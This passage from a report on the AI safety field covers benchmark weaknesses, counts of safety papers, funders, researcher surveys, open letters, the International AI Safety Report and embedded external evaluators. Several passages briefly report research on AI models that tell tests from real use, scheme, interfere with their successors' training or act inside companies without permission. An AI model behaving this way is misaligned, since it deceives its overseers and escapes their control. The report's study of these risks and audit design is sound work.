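Peer review has been a much less effective filter. All 445 benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came from the proceedings of leading conferences, and nearly all had at least one weakness. Reviewers also see a benchmark only once, before anyone knows whether it will become popular, leak into training data or saturate. Conferences have no routine way to withdraw their approval from a benchmark that later leaks or saturates.

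Reviewers could ask for better evidence when a benchmark is first submitted. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on advanced AI chips for their audit, but they have released the scores for every model and question. Researchers proposing a new bias benchmark could run it on some of the same models and check whether its scores agree with those from other bias tests or merely track reasoning ability. This would take far less computing time than the original audit, and NeurIPS could require it for submission.

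## What publication counts show about safety research organisations

Safety organisations publish some of their work at the large conferences and much elsewhere. The conferences' lists of accepted papers show that safety research has grown very quickly, and that most of the growth came from authors with no visible tie to a safety organisation.

### Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

In July 2026, a team with a grant from BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, released a classification of 55,794 papers accepted at these conferences since 2019. The team had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and choose one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class and gave each of them one of 17 subjects.

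| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Titles and abstracts give limited evidence of what a paper is about, and safety research is hard to separate from reliability research. But a constant rate of sorting errors could not have produced this rise. The model labelled only 0.3% of the 2019 papers as safety, so it wrongly included at most about 0.3% that year. The error rate may have risen since, because many more papers are now about language models, and most borderline cases are in that area. Some of the increase could therefore be ordinary language-model research that mentions safety in its abstract.

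Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with safety's share rising from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the study used models from the same DeepSeek family and almost the same classes. It also checked its labels with a second model, Google's Gemma. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but much less often on whether that concern was central to the paper (a kappa of 0.46). That second judgment removed 31% of the papers first classed as safety.

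The totals depend on how safety research is defined, so the direction of the trend is more certain than any single percentage. *How we define AI safety*, from ETO, a Georgetown University data project, includes any research on making AI systems work as intended with few side effects. That definition would cover much of the work the July team classed as reliability.

### Who is behind the papers

The July team also searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. It found links to these groups in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable text. Papers without a link rose from four to 804, which accounts for 85% of the growth.

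Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but the later years also show a decline. Over the whole period, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link. Excluding 2026, the figure was about 450 of 1,350, or a third. The 2026 share was around half that. The team thinks it missed about 10% of affiliations, and a list compiled by hand will also miss some new organisations. Correcting for the missing 10% would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

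The organisations' influence on everyone else is harder to measure. A university group might take up a problem because a safety organisation published an agenda or a dataset, and the paper's acknowledgements wouldn't necessarily show this. Or the group might study how to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers because chatbots have become the field's main subject. Both papers would count as outside work. Either way, safety organisations can no longer coordinate safety research just by coordinating their own staff, because most of the authors they would need to reach work elsewhere.

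### Subjects that hardly appear

Four subjects make up 73% of the safety papers in the July count, while several that safety organisations care about are almost absent.

| Main subject | July count (three conferences, 2019–2026) | Silva (ten conferences, 2020–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
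| Red-teaming (attacking models to find flaws) | 286 | 422 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. Both are significant interests among safety organisations. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes plans by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, to give Redwood Research, a pioneer of control, more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

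This is partly because each paper is labelled with only one main subject, so a study that trains a deceptive model and then examines its internals may count as interpretability. Relabelling a few dozen papers would still leave these subjects very small.

Conferences might be rejecting this work, or the organisations might not be submitting it. Lists of accepted papers don't show which, but running the same classifier on ICLR's public record of rejected submissions could. A high rejection rate for papers on control would suggest that conferences are a barrier, while a lack of submissions would suggest that the organisations are choosing not to submit them.

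For now, the evidence leans towards choice. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists more than 215 publications from the last four years, but the July team found only 48 conference papers for which it was the main organisation. The two figures are counted differently, since MATS also helps with papers that other institutions lead, but the gap is large.

Outsiders who count safety research keep missing work published on websites. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, counted posts on companies' research pages, and a reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate site. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, most of them found by following citations. Readers replied that this method missed good LessWrong posts and some results on Transformer Circuits, a website for interpretability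 research.

Conferences don't seem hostile to safety work in general. *You should go to ML conferences*, a post addressed to LessWrong readers, counts about a third of the best-paper awards at ICML as relevant to safety or alignment. Organisations may still choose to avoid conferences because of the delay, or because a negative result or a long speculative argument fits badly into nine pages, and the conferences' rules would partly explain that choice.

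### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time staff work on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini, visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety.

The technical figure roughly doubled in three years. The fivefold rise in the other group is less believable. The analysis estimates that group's growth at about 30% a year, which would turn 100 people into about 220 over three years. The published table also has 294 people at organisations that already existed in 2022, nearly three times the author's count for that year. Some of those organisations have grown, but he probably also counted more generously or found organisations he had missed. He cut his estimate for one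 organisation from ten people to four after readers disputed individual figures in the 2022 version, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*.

Readers of the 2025 version found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not the ten listed, and said many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant subjects. The most serious objection was that many people work on safety at institutions that don't use the label. The author agreed that he had really counted staff at safety organisations. The 804 unlinked papers from 2026 suggest that the people he left out now write most of the field's conference papers.

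The estimate dates from September 2025 and is probably too low now. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity, and BlueDot grew from 6 to 20 people within six months in 2026.

### Training programmes and shared offices

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is one of the main ways into these organisations. It matches each fellow with an experienced researcher for about 12 weeks and provides a stipend, housing and computing power. Some fellows can stay for another six months or more. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). Mentors and research groups came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, among others. Rival companies, nonprofits and a government body thus help train the same people, who take methods and contacts to their next jobs.

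MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and about 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams, including Apollo Research. It also reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in the field. These figures don't show how much MATS contributed, because it selects people who already want such careers and are likely to succeed, and there is no comparison group of similar applicants it rejected. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 123 survey replies, warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer.

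Fellows work in a shared office, and MATS's *Summer 2022* says that years later, alumni rate the connections they made with one another as the programme's largest effect. The London Initiative for Safe AI runs a shared space for the same purpose, and BlueDot is building a San Francisco campus for more than 200 people. People also meet at small events such as the Technical AI Safety Conference, a free one-day workshop that met in Oxford in May 2026 for the third time, according to AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events*.

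Coordination is easy partly because the same people hold several posts. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, also co-founded the London office, recommends grants through the funding platform Manifund and advises several other safety groups. He can quickly connect a new researcher with a mentor, office space and a funder. But if he underrates a researcher, that person may have trouble at several organisations.

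### Forums without referees

Researchers can publish an idea on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum the day they finish writing it, while conference authors wait months for a decision. Discussion on the forums is public, and authors can correct a post after publication. The headcount's author, for example, answered critics by name, removed a duplicate entry and lowered the technical total from 620 to 604.

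Although forum comments can catch factual errors quickly, nobody has to review a forum post. The corrections to the headcount came from readers who happened to know particular organisations, and a technical argument may attract no one who can check it. Conference reviewing is inconsistent, but every paper that passes the first checks gets a few readers who must write down their objections.

Forum readers may also hold the same assumptions. Silva describes the safety community as insular, with its own terms, sources and funders, and argues that it neglects harm to Black people. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences in the study. About 94% relied on automated measurements, and about 1% studied people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*,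 also found that safety and ethics researchers work largely separately.

Some of this separation follows from the definitions, since Silva's rules put most work on social bias under ethics. But the vocabulary of the abstracts, which the study coded separately, shows the same divide. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in terms of safety. Safety organisations can't fairly be blamed for all of this, because most recent safety papers come from outside them. The reliance on automated tests is probably common across machine learning.

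People in the safety community disagree about how much to engage with the conferences. The compiler of the 4,000-paper database suspects that most of the papers were written to advance academic careers and do little to prevent a catastrophe. On that view, a small community with a clear purpose is better off setting its own agenda. *You should go to ML conferences* concedes that the conferences are noisier than LessWrong, but guesses that they have two to three times as much relevant work on the safety of current kinds of AI. If that is roughly right, a researcher who reads only the forums misses most of this work.

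### One dominant funder

The July team found acknowledgements of Open Philanthropy in 120 safety papers. The next most acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appeared in ten. The 120 papers are about 5% of all the safety papers, so most published safety research doesn't visibly depend on Open Philanthropy, though the safety organisations depend on it much more.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares it with other funders, using public figures and some guesses:

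| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

Across all the funders Manifund lists, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to 54%. The real decline may be smaller, because the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round in 2026.

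A large funder can act quickly. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It also gave $160 million to start Resolution, an alignment research organisation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This saves months, but it also means two people's judgment can decide whether an organisation expands or closes.

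Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that this dependence changes how grantees behave. He recalls strategy meetings in which people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He also worries that everyone will share one funder's blind spots, and that a scandal or financial loss at that funder could hurt the whole field, as the collapse of the FTX Foundation did. Lewars acknowledges that he could gain if donors spread their money more widely, because he runs an advisory firm for donors and manages a fund.

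He also takes seriously the main counterargument, that having more funders makes it more likely that someone backs a harmful project. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project and a 40% chance of rejecting a good one. With five independent funders, the chance that at least one backs the harmful project is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the chance that all five reject the good one is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Adding funders therefore helps most where a bad grant only wastes money, and is riskier where a bad grant could do serious damage. Lewars favours a handful of large funders who share their assessments.

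Coefficient Giving agrees that the field needs more donors, and argued this publicly in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* adds that the organisation directed over $200 million across all causes that year from donors other than Good Ventures, its original backer. This makes its income more diverse, but the same staff still advise on where the money goes. Some grantees have spread their risk more directly by raising money from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's supporters.

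More donors won't necessarily bring more independent judgment. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but rely on a "tiny number" of advisers to find and check projects. If new foundations hire the same advisers, organisations may get the same answer from each foundation. Hiring some grantmakers from universities or the ethics side of the field would do more to widen the range of funded research.

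## Surveys, open letters and expert reports that speak for the field

Safety organisations also try to tell governments and the public what AI researchers think, mostly through surveys, open letters and expert reports. Each condenses many people's opinions into a short message, so the result depends heavily on whom the organisers include and what they ask.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts emailed everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or three other leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. The team offered respondents $50 each and kept the invitation vague so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed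 version under the same title in October 2025.

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume such machines would exist one day and say how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 58%, including many of the same people, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

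Each respondent also answered one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

| What respondents judged | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
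| Extinction or similar from future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On average, respondents gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI in general. It cannot be more likely, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine.

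Wording affected forecasts of timing even more. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked the question. AI researchers may be more consistent, but their 5% median is still a summary of opinion rather than a measurement of the risk.

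Some researchers thought the whole survey was slanted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence. The question about long-run outcomes did include that assumption, but the three extinction questions did not, and their medians were at least as high.

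Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funders, which included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and other supporters of effective altruism. This movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and has become increasingly concerned about AI.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the result can't be explained by respondents who were already worried about AI. Those who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the survey wasn't full of enthusiasts, but it doesn't account for sceptics like Dietterich who didn't take part. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions might have put off about 10% of non-respondents. If all of those people put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share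 giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 53%.

About 1,560 researchers who had recently published at leading venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Whatever the people who didn't answer the survey think, a substantial number of AI researchers take the possibility seriously.

The survey is much weaker evidence of agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it, along with an open letter, to support a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. The paper uses the 38% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but the other 62% gave it less. Respondents came closer to agreeing that society should give AI safety research more priority, which 70% supported, compared with 49% in 2016.

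### Surveys with other questions

A team at University College London (UCL) got a very different result by asking people to name a single worry. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers on arXiv. Only 3% said existential risk worried them most, fewer than named malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). The survey ran in June and July 2024, so its answers were 20 months old when the paper appeared.

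The two surveys are compatible. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. AI Impacts' respondents also put misinformation first when they rated eleven dangers, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals was not among their top five.

The 3% figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team used 51 categories, with separate ones for worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up as much as 12% of answers, slightly more than the largest single category. The true total may be lower because the team could put one answer in several categories.

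Each team has criticised the other's methods. AI Impacts puts UCL's response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Of the 99,516 people invited, the higher figure counts the 7,595 who started the survey, and the lower counts only the 4,260 whose responses were analysed. Even the higher figure is about half of AI Impacts' own response rate, and UCL offered no payment.

O'Donovan and colleagues object, more basically, that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. That is a fair criticism of headlines about a 5% risk, but a question that lets respondents name only one worry also hides a lot, including everyone's second choice.

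AAAI, a scientific society, combined a survey with an expert panel. Its president, Francesca Rossi, chaired the panel of 24 researchers, which wrote a report on 17 topics, according to AIhub (2025). AAAI (2025) also surveyed its whole community and received 475 responses, 67% of them from academics. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that usually means AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. The technology site TechSpot reports that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place.

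These answers come only from people who chose to reply, more than half of whom were in North America, according to The Decoder. They are also opinions about the methods of early 2025, and researchers may have changed their minds as the systems improved.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a newer survey published in November, found less optimism. Only 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, whereas a 2025 Pew Research Center survey had put the figure at 56% among AI experts. Opinion may have worsened, but the surveys also recruited different people, so the 23-point gap doesn't establish a trend. Both found that people who work on AI were more optimistic than the public. Similarly, 9% of researchers in the UCL survey thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey.

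### Three open letters

Surveys try to include people with no strong opinion. Open letters collect only supporters, and their influence depends largely on who those supporters are.

| | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
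| Message | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Well-known signatories | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon |

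The pause letter made the most specific request, so it is the easiest to judge. It got heavy press coverage, but the leading developers did not pause. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, within four months of signing.

The AI Impacts survey, taken about seven months after the letter, gives some idea of whether the signatories spoke for the field. It asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current speed. Only 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to a pause. The letter evidently represented a substantial minority who wanted more caution, but most respondents did not favour slowing down.

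The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asked for much less. Its single sentence called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no policy. According to the Center, it was meant to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. For a belief to be common knowledge, people must both hold it and know that others hold it. A researcher who worries about extinction may stay silent for fear of sounding foolish, and a list of respected signatories makes it easier to speak.

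The statement probably achieved that narrow aim. The heads of three leading AI companies had publicly endorsed a worry that many people had dismissed as science fiction. The statement's effect on policy is harder to isolate. Governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already given them reasons to pay attention.

The same sentence has since served as a survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of US voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A list of signatories doesn't show such differences because it leaves out people who read the letter and refused to sign.

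The Statement on Superintelligence went back to demanding action, calling for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than people. The ban would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. More than 700 people had signed at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right. By December 2026 the statement had not led to a ban.

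The signatories' names are more informative than their number. The institute verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the list, but anyone can sign, so the 134,015 signatures can't be converted into a percentage of researchers or voters.

Critics of open letters argue that signatures show that people think a subject matters, not that they agree about the reasons. For example, a person who wanted to stop AI development could sign the one-sentence statement, and so could a chief executive who thought the safest course was for his own company to build advanced AI first. Bannon and Prince Harry may also have quite different reasons for wanting a ban on superintelligence.

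People can support the same policy for different reasons, and a broad coalition can be more persuasive to politicians because its members disagree about so much else. Carrying out the policy is harder. The superintelligence statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how much public support would be enough or how governments would enforce the ban, and its signatories might well disagree about all of these. AAAI's respondents, 70% of whom had opposed a halt to AGI research a few months earlier, might not have accepted even the general idea of a ban, though AGI is less advanced than superintelligence.

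### The International AI Safety Report

An expert report can explain the reasons that an open letter leaves out. The governments at the Bletchley Park summit called for the *International AI Safety Report* series, which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. According to the policy institute IISD, the UK government commissioned the series and the UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat.

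According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to this latest edition, which Bengio chaired. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The panel gives technical feedback, but the independent experts collectively have full discretion over the content.

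Governments have less power over the AI report than over the best-known reports on climate change. Delegates to the UN's climate panel must approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes the text harder for governments to disown. The AI report's writers have more freedom, but governments can ignore the report more easily.

The writers handle dissent mainly by describing where the evidence is thin or experts disagree. They don't publish a vote on each conclusion, so readers can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects near-unanimous uncertainty or a compromise between two confident camps. A Delphi study is a more formal alternative, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and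 colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts. The method shows when experts change their minds, but it can also pull them towards the majority, much as conference reviewers agree more after reading one another's comments.

The 2026 edition came out on 3 February, shortly before an international summit in India. It concluded that AI had continued to improve, especially at mathematics, coding and working autonomously. It also warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. Some developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out the models helping novices make biological weapons.

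IISD says that the report "recommends" layering several kinds of protection, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reporting. Australia's Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated for the new edition, says that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Both descriptions are reasonable. The report doesn't tell governments which laws to pass, but if it finds that no single safeguard is reliable, readers will conclude that they need several.

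The report's independence also has limits. Bengio signed both 2023 letters and that year put the chance of AI turning out catastrophically at 20%. His public position doesn't make the evidence wrong, and more than 100 contributors and a panel from many countries can challenge him, but a sceptic might trust the report more if it had co-chairs with opposing views. The UN now also has a scientific panel on AI, backed by a much wider membership.

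### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is aimed more at researchers and funders. It came out of a meeting held in Singapore that April to coincide with ICLR. More than 100 people from companies, universities and governments attended, including Americans and Chinese. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment.

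The safety report summarises what is known, while the Singapore Consensus lists what researchers should find out next. This makes agreement easier, because two experts who disagree about whether AI could escape human control can both support research on how to detect it. The Singapore Consensus also identifies research that competitors could share without giving up an advantage, such as ways to verify safety claims. Rival companies and countries have a reason to cooperate on this research even if they barely trust each other.

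Publishing a list of priorities doesn't guarantee that researchers will work on them. Few papers in the July 2026 conference count dealt with control in the narrow sense of restraining a model that tries to do harm. The Singapore Consensus uses the word more broadly, to include monitoring and ways to shut systems down, so the count doesn't show that researchers ignored the document. Funders could test its influence by tracking submissions on each of its priorities before and after 2025.

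### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Some researchers think even sincere warnings about extinction do damage. When the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers replied that it distracted from harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction was "being used as a smokescreen" to draw attention away from more urgent problems.

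Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the choice of venues. AI Impacts recruited authors from six general conferences and journals but left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish at those ethics conferences might have answered differently, but they are too few to have changed the overall medians much if AI Impacts had simply added them to the pool.

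Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that "the different concerns all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Her survey also asked about misinformation, inequality, bias and authoritarian control, and half of the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction. The Future of Life Institute has also campaigned on both kinds of harm. In October 2023, the institute and the youth group Encode Justice proposed US policies to address present harms and emerging threats. The institute also lists a March 2026 declaration that opposes replacing people with machines and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

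The surveys support Grace's reply about individual researchers, because many of the same people worry about both. They can't show whether the two causes compete for money or politicians' time. A foundation can't spend the same money on both extinction risk and discrimination, and a minister has time for a limited number of meetings. Some measures serve both causes, such as requiring companies to report incidents or let outsiders test their models. The conflict is sharper over remedies such as compensation for artists or rules on automated hiring, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

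O'Donovan and colleagues would prefer policymakers and researchers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public. Their survey shows that this focus would have support, since researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. But people's main worries are a poor guide to rare disasters. In 2018, few people would have named a pandemic as their main worry, yet governments had good reason to prepare for one.

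### Position papers

Conferences also publish this kind of argument as position papers. ICML opened a track for them in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Authors must defend a claim at length, respond to objections and satisfy reviewers who may disagree with them. A position paper therefore gives the reasons that an open letter omits, though it usually presents the views of only a few people.

Position papers are well placed to influence conferences because conference organisers are among their readers. For example, ICML offered its best reviewers free registration a year after Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee called for such rewards. The organisers may have planned this anyway, but they at least had a worked-out proposal to consider.

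There is much less evidence that position papers reach anyone outside the field. Nobody delivers them to a summit, and a civil servant would have to pick out the useful ones from hundreds of papers written for machine learning researchers. Conferences could ask the International AI Safety Report's writers which policy questions most need debate, and invite papers for and against. They could then send the best pair to the governments on the report's advisory panel, with a short summary approved by both sides.

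## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Conferences, benchmarks and expert reports mostly depend on what AI developers choose to release. Reviewers see the paper that authors submit, and a leaderboard ranks the models that companies enter. Many of a developer's most important safety claims are about things outsiders can't see, such as a model that only the developer's staff use, or the monitoring meant to catch that model misbehaving. Independent evaluators need to examine private evidence to check these claims.

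Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in early 2025. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

More time for testing would not solve the whole problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst harm could happen inside a company long before a model's release, for example if the model interfered with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't judge from the model alone. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it normally would.

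Apollo's approach is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI began allowing such evaluators in autumn 2026.

### METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe. In the earlier *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its work has since moved much closer to auditing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

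Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation, and builds tools for analysing what AI agents do. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, studies how audits should be run. Its director, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI.

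Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Access and trust | What auditors can judge | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of one system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier AI |
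| AAL-2 | More private information, and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less on trust | The company's systems, procedures and risks as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a company that is trying to mislead its auditors | Whether significant deception has occurred | Not yet feasible |

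The private information could include a model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors would get more of it at higher levels. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a company can change a model within days of an audit.

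Six of the paper's many authors worked at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could benefit from more demand for audits. Still, the paper openly acknowledges the limits of current methods. A rival company or hostile government would probably want an audit at something like AAL-4 before accepting a clean result, and nobody can yet provide one.

### From operating conditions to the White House accord

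In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, published a standard, AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. For example, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist so that readers can see the terms they worked under. METR applied the standard in its early 2026 pilot.

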